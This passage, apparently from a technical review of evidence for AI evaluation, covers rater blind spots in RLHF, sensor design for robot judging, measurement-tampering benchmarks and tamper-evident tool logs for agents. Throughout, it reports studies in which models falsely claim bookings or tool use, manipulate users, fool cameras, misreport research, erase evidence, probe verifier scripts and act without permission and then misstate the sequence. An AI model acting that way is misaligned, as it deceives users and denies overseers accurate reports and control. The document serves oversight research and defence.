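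They reran only one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human study, so nobody has shown how often people would approve wrong answers from the corrected model. For programming, they only inspected the data. The code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, though they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they object to calling this experiment a standard RLHF pipeline and dispute the size of its effects.

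Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They had not prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people, and they had left out the story to imitate a rater with no time to check a long article. They added that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software and among companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never explained these choices, and that the earlier studies it followed gave judges other help, such as a check on whether quotations were genuine.

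A reward model that can't see the story is too pessimistic a stand-in for a hurried human rater, who can search the text for a name or check one quotation in three minutes. But the human study's results are still valid for the model that the judges saw, whatever made it turn out that way. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, but fairly good evidence about training against a judge who lacks the source. It also shows that giving the source to human raters isn't enough. If the reward model that learns from them doesn't receive it too, the model is still trained against a judge that can't check anything.

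### When users give the ratings

Developers can also train on feedback from users, such as a thumbs up at the end of a chat. This feedback costs almost nothing to collect, but users often see less of an agent's work than a paid rater would. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant that books flights and other tickets on feedback from users simulated by another language model. The booking tool returned an error, but the users could not see the tool calls. They tended to give bad feedback when the assistant mentioned the error and good feedback when it claimed success. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that it had made the booking. This is the deceptive inflation that theory predicts, and it emerged in a model that had already been through safety training.

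The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a false booking, which the traveller will eventually discover. The filter did not change what users could see, so they still gave the assistant a bad rating when it mentioned an error.

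In another test, the assistant talked to simulated users about problems such as drug use. Only 2% of them responded well to harmful encouragement, but the assistant learned to recognize those users and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly show the problem. This result concerns susceptible users, whereas the missing evidence affects every user of the booking assistant equally.

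Neither test involved real users. Williams and colleagues cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as support from real people, but the re-examination, which Carroll also co-wrote, has since weakened that support.

### Rating after the consequences

A rater who cannot inspect the source may still be able to judge how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, tried this with a shopping chatbot that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. If the chatbot wrongly says that a television has 8K resolution, a customer who needs that feature might buy it and rate the chatbot highly before finding out. In hindsight training, a language model simulates the purchase and its result before the chatbot is rated.

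The simulation may be wrong, but its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. An exaggerated description can raise the customer's expectations, but it does not change whether the simulated television has 8K resolution, so it no longer gets the chatbot a better rating.

The researchers had 200 online participants each talk to either a chatbot trained this way or one trained on immediate ratings. The utility score was −1 for a product that failed the customer's requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

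| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings alone showed almost no difference between the chatbots. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar divergence. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common in a marketplace test.

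The language model Llama-3.1-70B, not humans, supplied both the ratings and the simulated outcomes used in training. Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because one fact determines whether the purchase was a mistake. The consequences of a legal opinion or a change to a large program may take years to appear and depend on many other events, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such cases.

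### Faults that raters see and still reward

More evidence helps only if raters would penalize the fault once they saw it and the rating format lets them do so. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested a case where raters could already see the fault. They trained a model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and usually preferred the good ones. Human raters did too. In the paper's survey, the preferred answer contained "AI" and the rejected one did not in 36% of pairs, while the reverse was true in only 1.3%.

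Preference labels don't include the reason for the choice, so the reward model learned to give higher scores for the word "AI" as well as for quality. Training raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. The researchers then tried four reward models from elsewhere, all of which scored answers without the word higher when the content was otherwise similar. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers still increased the word's frequency, because the better answers contained it. The same selection method increased nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla and Nike, sexist claims and talk of self-preservation.

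Two existing defences, both specially designed reward models, kept the share of biased answers to 59% and 67%, but the resulting answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third reward model, the answers won over 90% of the time, but all of them were biased. When Hahm and colleagues made biased and unbiased answers equally good, the bias did not grow. This suggests showing raters pairs of answers that differ in little besides the suspect trait, which requires someone to suspect the trait first. The researchers engineered the link between bias and quality, and it is unclear whether ordinary training produces such links strongly enough to matter.

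### What better evidence costs

Giving evaluators less evidence and planning to catch bad ratings later is risky. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences between two texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal halved only once one-sixth to one-third of the labels were wrong, and by then the usual accuracy measure had barely changed.

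The most direct remedy is to give raters the full source and time to read it. A QuALITY story takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At three minutes each, 10,000 judgments take 500 hours without that reading, and 3,000 hours if raters read a new story for every judgment. The total drops to about 750 hours if each rater answers ten questions about the same story. Giving the reward model the full source also takes more computing. Each of Chandna and colleagues' runs with full stories took about three days on eight A100 graphics processors. If the source is confidential or too long to use in full, raters will have to work from part of it.

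Excerpts take less time to read than the full source, but whoever selects them controls what the rater can discover. The model in training should not select them, because the trained model in the QuALITY experiment readily picked out misleading passages. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested excerpts selected by a separate AI assistant. Raters had to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. When it showed only search results and selected evidence, it helped raters where it was right, and its mistakes did not make their ratings worse.

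The researchers sent people only the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate. Combined accuracy was 89.3% when raters worked without help and 91.3% when they had the excerpts. The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, so a developer would have to keep measuring it. The study measured only the accuracy of the ratings and did not train a model on them.

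Giving evaluators more time without more evidence is easy, but its value is uncertain. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit. Their programming evaluators used more than nine of their ten minutes on average, so the limit may have held them back, but they could also have spent extra time running more of the simple tests that wrong programs already passed. A fuller set of tests looks more useful. When the researchers rewarded programs only for passing every benchmark test, correctness improved and evaluators' approval of wrong programs rose much less than before. However, someone has to write those tests, and for many kinds of work none exist.

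Delayed rating works well when raters cannot read the source or would not understand it, provided the outcome becomes clear. Waiting for real outcomes slows training and exposes people to the mistakes the ratings are supposed to prevent. Simulating the outcome avoids both problems, but the developer must keep the chatbot's reply out of the simulator's prompt. Otherwise, a persuasive reply could influence the outcome the rater sees.

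## Choosing camera views and screenshots

Camera footage misled human raters in the 2017 experiments that trained simulated robots on ratings of video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. OpenAI does not report how many raters this fooled, but looking harder might not have helped them, because a camera image does not directly record depth.

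A simple camera places a point from the scene at position *u* in the image:

*u* = *f* · *x*/*z*

Here *x* is the point's sideways distance from the camera's central line, *z* is its distance in front of the lens, and *f* is the focal length. Suppose the hand is at *x* = 4 cm and *z* = 40 cm, and the object is at *x* = 6 cm and *z* = 60 cm. Both appear at *u* = *f*/10. If their heights in the image also match, they fall on the same image point, and a sharper picture would not separate them. A side camera looking across the scene would show the 20 cm difference in depth.

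The second camera has to be far enough from the first for a rater to see the hand and the object apart. If it sits *b* centimetres to the side and faces the same way, they appear *f* · *b*/120 pixels apart in its image, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a 1 cm shift separates them by 5 pixels, which a rater could easily miss in a moving clip, and a 12 cm shift separates them by 60 pixels.

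OpenAI kept the camera where it was and added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could estimate depth. This takes less effort than showing a second video, but raters have to understand the lines and pay attention to them. The researchers added the lines to address a failure they had already noticed.

### Adding views, depth and touch

The blind-spot exercise shows what each extra sensor would add. In this table, the depth camera measures only the distance to each surface, and the touch sensor is in the robot's fingers.

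| What happened | Front camera | Side camera | Depth camera at the front | Touch sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hand stopped 20 cm in front of the object | Looks like a grasp | Shows the gap | Shows the gap | No contact |
| The fingers stopped half a millimetre short of the object | Looks like a grasp | Looks like a grasp | Usually looks like a grasp | No contact |
| The hand grasped an object of the right shape but the wrong colour | Shows the colour | Shows the colour | Looks correct | Contact, as expected |
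| The hand dropped the object just after the recording ended | Looks like a grasp | Looks like a grasp | Looks like a grasp | Contact, as expected |

The half-millimetre gap is hard to see because, with the same focal length, one pixel covers a millimetre at 60 cm. A touch sensor would reveal the gap, but its readings cannot show the evaluator which object the fingers are touching or whether that object ended up in the right place.

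Depth cameras also have limitations. *StereoPolicy* (2026), a study of how robots perceive objects, shows that transparent objects often produce missing or noisy depth readings. A depth camera also views the scene from only one position, which can leave parts hidden. In *Learning Geometrically-Grounded Amodal 3D Representations for View-Generalizable Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a study of robots working from changed camera positions, some views of a robot opening a drawer or taking money out of a safe hid one side of the scene almost completely.

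Few experiments isolate the effect of a second view on judgments of success. *I-FailSense* (2025) includes one, in which a specially trained AI model had to detect when a simulated robot had done something other than what it was told. The model's error rate was 10% with one external camera and 12% when it also had the robot's own view. A general-purpose model without the special training had error rates of 32% and 31%. The second view made little difference, perhaps because an external camera already shows most of what matters when a robot carries out the wrong instruction. The result is little evidence of whether a second view helps with other failures, such as a hand that stops short of an object.

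Comparing results across datasets can be misleading. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports that its AI judge was 86% accurate on a dataset of robot attempts filmed by one camera and 77% accurate on a dataset filmed by three. But a person steered the robot in the first dataset and the robot ran on its own in the second, so the difference does not show that extra cameras reduce accuracy.

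A camera's position can matter more than the number of cameras. In *ROVER* (2025), AI models estimated a robot's progress on a task. They did best with a camera on the robot's wrist and worse with fixed cameras to its left or right, probably because the arm or the object sometimes blocked the view.

### When the views disagree

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 AI judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best judge averaged 0.77 in balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Guessing scores 0.50. Judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved and badly when it depended on contact. On a set of assembly tasks, no judge scored above 0.60, even though two external cameras and one on the robot's wrist recorded the attempts.

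One failure in the collection resembles the 2017 case. A robot had to put grapes in a box, but its jaws never closed. The grapes seemed to be in its grip from the first camera, but the other two showed them still on the table. The judge received all three views and called the attempt a success. Because those views already showed the failure, a fourth camera would not have addressed the cause of the mistake. Navasardyan and colleagues read through some of the errors and found that the judge often noticed something doubtful but assumed success anyway. This was an informal check of one model, and human evaluators may be better at reconciling views.

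Enlarging the relevant part of the picture helped a little. An AI model was given four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and drew a box around the area that would show whether the attempt had worked. The researchers then gave the judge only that area from each fixed camera. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, and on the assembly tasks it rose from 0.567 to 0.591. The change corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 others wrong, which is a good reason to let evaluators see the full frame as well.

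Four of the sources also included recordings of forces or sound, but the judges received only pictures and the instruction. These recordings would be a good way to test whether evidence of contact helps in cases where adding cameras did not.

### Choosing the moments to show

An evaluator who sees only the end of an attempt has to infer the rest. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an AI judge on about 52,600 robot attempts and tested it on 459 from laboratories and robots new to it. The judge's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was 0.776 when it saw only the final frame. It was 0.890 when the judge saw ten frames from the main camera plus a final frame from any others.

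That comparison changes the number of moments and the number of cameras at the same time. Another result suggests that the first few frames matter most. The model Chen built the judge on scored 0.880 with four frames from one camera and 0.900 with the fuller set, although the wording of its instructions also changed.

Even a complete clip may not show whether the robot succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 clips that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared publicly, each from a different dataset, and that person found the outcome ambiguous in 65. With only one labeller, some of the ambiguity may reflect that person's caution. Evaluators still need a "cannot tell" option, because otherwise they have to guess between success and failure on such clips. If many answers for a task are "cannot tell", the designer should move the camera or add a sensor.

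### When the sensors can be altered

The robot hand exploited a working camera, but a more capable system might interfere with the camera itself. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault while people judge its work from camera footage. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the diamond would still appear to be safe, and training on people's approval would reward the system.

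A second camera might reveal the picture, unless someone has faked that camera's view too. Each additional sensor makes it harder to fake all the evidence, but the evaluator can't be sure the readings are genuine just because they agree. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how to train the AI system to report what it knows about the diamond, which may include information missing from the footage.

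*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a version of the vault written as a list in a short Python program. The list initially contains an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then run commands that may change the list. The three measurements taken afterwards are the highest shine of anything in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

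In one example, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector has already changed the program so that it always reports a diamond's shine and always prints the word. All three measurements now indicate that the diamond is there, although it is gone. A detection method has to distinguish such cases from those in which the diamond is really there. It can learn from simple programs where the measurements are always right, but for the harder programs it has only the measurements, not the true answers.

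One method uses disagreement between measurements. A failed attempt at tampering may fake the shine but not the printed word, so the measurements contradict each other. The researchers trained a detector to recognize how a language model's internal activity differs in those cases, then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive.

This method and three others beat simple alternatives on the diamond programs. It is unclear how much room for improvement remains, because Roger and colleagues write in the text that none of the four came close to a detector trained on the true answers, but in their summary table they describe all four as close to it. On stories about an AI system that may deceive a financial auditor, the disagreement method did best but was far from perfect.

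In their most realistic dataset, the task is to judge whether a program that passes all its tests is correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first would pass if the tests were 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No method did much better than the simple alternatives on this dataset. The researchers wrote or generated all the failures and did not train an AI system to tamper, so the results do not show how often such a system would tamper or how well it would hide the tampering.

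Methods that read a model's internal activity may also fail if someone tries to defeat them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites evidence that adversaries can disguise this activity, and instead uses influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a model's output.

When one sensor indicates success and another does not, human evaluators should also investigate the conflict before giving a verdict, rather than going with the majority. This would have been enough to catch the problem in the grapes example, where two cameras contradicted the first. Designers can make tampering harder by putting at least one sensor beyond the AI system's control and by choosing sensors that no single change could fool. Three cameras that send their pictures through the same computer offer less protection than three independent ones, because one change to that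 computer could alter all three pictures.

### What screenshots establish

An agent that works on a computer leaves evidence with similar gaps. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, describes a task in which an agent has to turn a workbook of invoices into a PDF that highlights the overdue ones. For a task like this, each kind of evidence answers a different question:

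| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | The application displayed a message that the export was complete | Whether the file exists and what it contains |
| Sequence of screenshots | The agent highlighted certain rows before it exported the file | Changes between captures or outside the visible window |
| Page structure, if the application runs in a browser | The exact text and values on the page, including parts the agent did not scroll to | How the page looked and whether the server saved the values |
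| Check for the file | A PDF exists in the right folder | Whether its contents are correct |
| Opening the PDF beside the workbook | Which invoices the PDF highlights now | How the agent produced it and what else it changed |

Page structure is the text, fields and buttons that a browser uses to build a web page. It can show whether a box is ticked when the screenshot is too blurry to tell. A screenshot shows how the page was laid out, such as whether a warning covered the button the agent was trying to press. Neither page structure nor a screenshot shows what the server recorded.

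A sequence of screenshots is especially useful for finding actions that had no effect. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Repeating an action that changed nothing was the most common cause of genuine failure in the study, at 29.5%. Software could flag many of these runs by looking for repeated actions between identical screenshots, although a page that is still loading would cause some false alarms.

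Evaluators should see screenshots from both before and after an action. *NorthCUA* notes that the screen after a click may not show where the click was, particularly if a new page has opened. Its software therefore marks the click on the earlier screenshot and leaves the later one unmarked. This is meant to help the agent, but a human evaluator has the same difficulty.

### How much difference the screenshots make

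Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures using automatic checks, such as comparing an answer with a reference text or inspecting the final state of an application. Two AI judges examined the reasoning, actions and screenshots from every run. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the AI judges disagreed.

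They concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 22%. In 16 runs the agent had completed the task, and in another seven the task was impossible or something outside the agent's control had blocked it. One task was to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. The evidence was insufficient to decide five more runs.

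The researchers then removed the screenshots from what the AI judges saw. One judge changed its verdict on 12 runs and the other on 13. They also recognized fewer completed tasks that had been wrongly marked as failed, with one judge dropping from 14 to 8 and the other from 10 to 6. The judges still had the actions and written reasoning, but these were a poor substitute for seeing the result.

People also disagree when they have plenty of visual evidence. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged 931 runs by agents that operate phones. They could watch a video, step through the screenshots and read the agent's actions and reasoning. Two students who judged the same run agreed 88.4% of the time. When they disagreed, they discussed the run and settled on a label, so the final labels may be better than any one student's judgments.

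Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, so their results don't show how many recorded successes were wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 apparently successful runs from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with human verdicts, and judged that eight had failed. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose a picture of a phone screen, a mistake that was easy to see. The 30 runs came from a selected group, so eight in 30 is not an estimate for web agents in general.

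### Checking the application itself

A live check inspects the application, files or accounts after the agent has finished. It can expose a false confirmation message, but only if it tests for the right thing. Two benchmarks in the audit used live checks. WorkArena, which tests office tasks, inspects particular database records, and the audit found no wrong failure verdicts among its 24 runs. OSWorld, which tests desktop tasks, inspects the final state of the machine, and ten of its 57 failure verdicts were wrong. In eight of those, the agent had reached a valid result that the check did not allow for.

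These samples are small, and a true error rate of about one in ten could still produce no errors in 24 runs. Still, the OSWorld cases show that direct access to the environment state does not guarantee a correct verdict. A person reviewing a rejected result can recognize an unexpected valid solution, provided they can see both the result and the original request.

*NorthCUA* combines live checks with saved records. Its evaluator is an AI agent, but a person with the same access could follow the procedure. In the invoice example, the evaluator first finds the recorded export command, which shows only that the agent under evaluation tried to export something. It then checks that the file exists, opens the PDF, and compares it with the workbook. If the evidence does not settle a question, the evaluator can mark it unresolved.

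Evaluators still need the saved records because an agent can reach a correct final state through a bad process. It might produce the right PDF after deleting a file without permission, or after sending the invoices to the wrong person and then correcting the address. An evaluator who checks only the PDF would approve both runs.

Inspecting the evidence can also change it. Opening a document may update its modification date, and clicking through a website may mark messages as read. In the *NorthCUA Technical Report*, the software therefore saves the final state before the evaluator begins and keeps a separate record of everything the evaluator does. Otherwise, an investigator might later blame the agent for a change the evaluator made.

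All this requires the environment to stay available after the agent stops. The operator can delay shutting down a virtual machine, though this uses more computing resources. On the public web, pages change and sites begin to block visitors. Several of the impossible tasks in the audit involved search engines that no longer worked or pages that required visitors to prove they were human. The live check should therefore take place as soon as possible after the run, and its record should include the time.

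## Keeping tool logs that the agent does not write

The saved records that evaluators need alongside a live check can come from several layers, and each layer reveals different failures.

### One email at four layers

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a signed contract to a client, Dana. The first layer of evidence is the agent's own messages. The agent finishes by writing "I've sent Dana the contract", which proves only that it claimed to have sent it.

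The second layer is the software that runs the agent's tools. A language model can only produce text, so to use a tool, it writes a request that the software carries out. The software then gives the model the result, and it can record both the request and the result without the agent's help. Here the tool log contains a call to the email tool at 14:02:07, with Dana's address, the file name `contract.pdf` and the reply "accepted, message 8841". An evaluator can tell from this entry that the agent asked to send the email, but not whether Dana received it or whether `contract.pdf` was the signed version.

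At the third layer, the operating system can record that a mail program started, opened `contract.pdf` and sent 412 kilobytes to the email provider's server. This layer matters most when the agent writes a script and runs it with one command. The tool log then has a single line, while the operating system's record can list every file the script opened and every computer it contacted. Email programs normally encrypt the connection, so this record would not show the email's recipient or text.

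The fourth layer is the outside service. The email provider's records can show that the user's account sent message 8841 to Dana's address, and whether Dana's mail server accepted or returned it.

| Layer | What it proves | What it misses | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's messages | The agent made this claim | Whether anything happened | Yes, it writes them |
| The software that runs the tools | The agent made this request and the tool gave this reply | What the tool did internally, and anything after the reply | Only if its tools can reach the stored log or the software itself |
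| The operating system | Which programs ran, which files they touched and which computers they contacted | The content of encrypted traffic, and what the other computer did with it | Yes, if it has administrator rights on the machine that keeps the record |
| The outside service | What the service accepted, and from which account | Who was using a shared account, and anything that happened elsewhere | Usually only what the account allows, such as emptying the "Sent" folder |

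The layer closest to the outcome is not always the most revealing. If the agent never sent the email, the expected entry is missing from all of the last three layers. If Dana's server returns the message an hour later, only the provider's record shows it. But if a script also sends the contract to a stranger through a different provider, the first provider's record shows nothing wrong, and the best clue is an unexpected connection in the operating system's record.

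None of these records would show that the agent had attached an old, unsigned version with the same file name. The software can guard against this by storing a hash of the attachment, a short fingerprint that it computes from the file's contents. Two versions of the contract would have different hashes.

An operator who cannot keep every layer should start with the tool log, because it covers every tool and takes few resources to keep. The next priority is the operating system's record for an agent that runs its own code, or the service's record for one that sends messages or spends money.

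### Claims with no action behind them

Even a list of the tools an agent has can expose a false claim. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a 2025 study by the research laboratory Transluce, examined an OpenAI model that had no tool for running code. The model still claimed to have run Python programs, and in one conversation it said it had done so on a laptop outside the chat. It often defended such claims when users questioned them, so asking it again was a poor check.

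When the agent has the right tool, the evaluator has to check whether the agent called it. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports a test of a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. In 8 of 50 turns, the agent used phrases such as "I've logged" or "I've updated the working note" although the record contained no matching tool call. This was one example from 47 test configurations, so it does not give a general rate, and Bousetouane is affiliated with the maker of the testing software. The phrases also include "I'll verify", a promise that the agent could have kept in a later turn. Evaluators should treat promises separately and look for the matching call in later turns.

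Another of Bousetouane's tests shows why the agent should not be responsible for the log. A financial agent had to call a logging tool after every substantive discussion of a client's finances. Such discussion occurred in 40 turns, but the agent called the tool 10 times. An evaluator who relied on that log would have had no entry for most of the conversation. Software could have saved all 50 turns automatically.

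Longer projects leave more records to compare with the agent's report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks, most of them based on recently published papers. Each agent worked alone from the first idea to a written report. An AI judge compared the 800 reports with the code, logs and data the agents left behind. Of the reports, 72.1% described a method that the code did not implement, and 60.5% made claims that no run supported.

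Access to those files seems to have helped the judge. On 50 runs labelled by human experts, it found 80.7% of the failures the experts had identified, while a model that saw only the transcript found 63.5%. The judge also had a detailed rubric and could run code, so the files may not explain the whole difference.

Comparing the report with the code is still not enough, because a program can contain code that it does not run. In one task, an agent had to search for a setting that would reduce errors in a quantum computer. It submitted a program that contained a real search, but the search was switched off by default. When the benchmark scored the program, it returned an answer that the agent had stored in it, which had probably come from that search in an earlier session. A reader who skimmed the code would have found the method the task asked for. To discover that the program had not used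 it, an evaluator would need to know which part of the code ran.

Most of this evidence came from files that the agents had written. It exposed false claims because the agents had not made the files agree with their reports. An agent that wanted to hide something could edit its files, so evaluators also need records that the agent cannot alter.

### Records that survive the run

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, used a separate recorder of this kind. They gave 15 models a routine data-processing task in a folder that also contained an untrusted file. Code in that file could run during ordinary work without the user or the agent asking for it. The code only wrote a harmless marker file, but an attacker could have used the same vulnerability to do damage.

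A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded each time a file in the folder, or at the marker's location, was created, changed, renamed or removed. The researchers compared this record with the times of the agent's commands and counted the code as having run only if the two sources agreed. By this standard, the code ran in 62 of 90 trials.

In 46 of those 62 trials, the agents wrote something that showed awareness of the risk, but only 13 trials ended with a report that mentioned the security problem. Three of those 13 reports denied that the code had run, although independent records showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times.

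Looking at the folder afterwards could also mislead an evaluator. In 10 of the 62 trials, the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker by the end. In another trial, the code never ran, but the agent saved its own report at the marker's location, where an evaluator would have expected evidence of the problem. The history of changes distinguished these cases.

At least one agent also read the scripts of a file-system watcher "to understand how completion is verified". Reading a recorder's code does not alter its records, but an agent that can find the recorder may be able to stop or work around it. Operators should therefore run the recorder under an account the agent cannot use, and preferably outside the virtual machine where the agent works.

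The study used one simple agent program and three trials per model in each of two conditions, and some agents suspected a test, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the three false denials still show that a report can discuss a security problem openly but be wrong about whether it happened.

### Showing the log to the agent

If agents misreport their work, developers might try giving them an accurate log of it before the agents write their reports. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) tested this in *The Agent Knew*, using simulated office tasks in which agents sometimes acted without permission.

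In one run, the user wanted to reduce a cloud computing bill. The agent learned that another team had reserved a group of computers and that it was not allowed to stop them. It stopped them twice anyway, then asked for permission as if it had not yet acted. The owner refused, and the agent's report presented the shutdown as an option the owner had ruled out.

Here the request, the refusal and the shutdown all happened, but the report misled the user about their order. A tool log with reliable times would show the true order immediately. A late request, meaning a request for permission made after the action it concerns, is also a useful warning sign. Among 1,081 runs in which an agent knew the relevant fact and broke the rule anyway, the report was false in 70% of those with a late request and 8% of the others. Part of this gap reflects differences between models and tasks, but when the researchers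 adjusted for both, a false report was still 2.8 times as likely after a late request. Software could flag late requests.

To test different ways of asking for the report, the researchers restarted runs from just before the agent wrote it and changed only the final request. In runs with a late request for permission, adding an automatic log of the agent's actions reduced false reports from 80% to 71%. Reminding the agent to check its report against the actions it had carried out increased false reports.

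The researchers also tried a transparency instruction, which told the agent to claim only what the record supported and to disclose anything that had failed or was not permitted. In another version, the agent had to fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table gives the share of false reports in runs with a late request.

| Model | Plain request for a report | Transparency instruction | Four fields |
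|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 76% | 34% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 84% | 75% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68% | 77% | 73% |

The transparency instruction worked much better than the log for Muse, but false reports became more common with gpt-oss. Late requests were rare in Gemma-4 and gpt-oss, so their figures probably rest on few runs. Another AI model decided which reports were false, and about 9% of those it labelled false in a validation set were not.

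The log may have helped so little because it contained almost nothing new to the agents, who had already received the result of every call. An evaluator who has seen only the report would find new information in the log, which directly contradicts the report. Developers should therefore give the log to the evaluator, whether or not they also show it to the agent.

The four fields can still make an evaluator's job easier. In one run, gpt-oss used a colleague's personal access token. The model left this out of its ordinary report, but when it had to fill in the "limitation" field, it wrote that no step had involved a policy violation. The second report was worse, but it contained a specific claim that someone could check against the log.

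### What to record

These cases suggest a minimum set of fields. The examples return to Dana's contract.

| Field | Example | What it helps an evaluator detect |
|---|---|---|
| Run, model version and account | Run 512, acting through the sales account | Actions by another person or agent on the same account |
| Tools and permissions available | Email and file reading, but no code tool | Claims to have used a tool that the agent lacked |
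| Entry number, with start and end times | Entry 17, 14:02:07 to 14:02:09 | Missing entries, and permission requests that came too late |
| Exact arguments | Dana's address, subject, text and file name | The right tool used on the wrong person or file |
| Full result, including errors | "Accepted, message 8841" | Failures that the agent reported as successes |
| Approvals | Who approved which exact action, and when | Approval of something other than what the agent did |
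| Effects on the system | Programs started, files changed, connections made, and file hashes before and after | Side effects, hidden steps and evidence that the agent later deleted |
| The service's own reference | Message 8841 | Tool results with no matching event at the service |
| Gaps in recording | Recorder restarted at 14:10 | Silence that an evaluator might mistake for inactivity |

Software should fill in every field and record the arguments as the tool receives them. If it has to shorten a long result, it should note this in the entry and keep the original length and hash. The times should come from a clock that the agent cannot change.

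Text records take little space. The 800 research runs contained about 73,000 tool calls, which would fill less than a gigabyte at 10 kilobytes each. Screenshots and copies of files need far more, so an operator may delete those sooner and keep only their hashes.

### Where to keep the log, and for how long

The recorder should send each entry to a separate machine as soon as the entry is complete. Its account there should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the agent should have no access to that account. Logs also contain passwords, private messages and customers' details. The recorder should remove passwords and access tokens before it saves an entry, and the operator should limit who can read the rest.

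The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, offers a starting point for deciding how long to keep logs. It requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers, and the organizations that use these systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Many agents that write code or order food would not count as high-risk.

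These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems that form part of other products have until 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope. For most systems, the Act describes what logs should make possible, such as identifying risks, but does not list the fields they need.

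Six months is a reasonable minimum for other agents too, but some failures take longer to discover. A mistake in a yearly tax return may go unnoticed until the next one. Operators should keep logs for longer than a failure is likely to go unnoticed, where privacy law allows it, and suspend deletion as soon as someone reports an incident.

### Making alteration evident

Operators can make changes to a log visible by linking its entries. The recorder computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

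*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash and *H* is the function that computes hashes. Suppose someone alters entry 40 in a log of 92 entries. The stored hash for entry 40 no longer matches. If they replace that hash, the stored hash for entry 41 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

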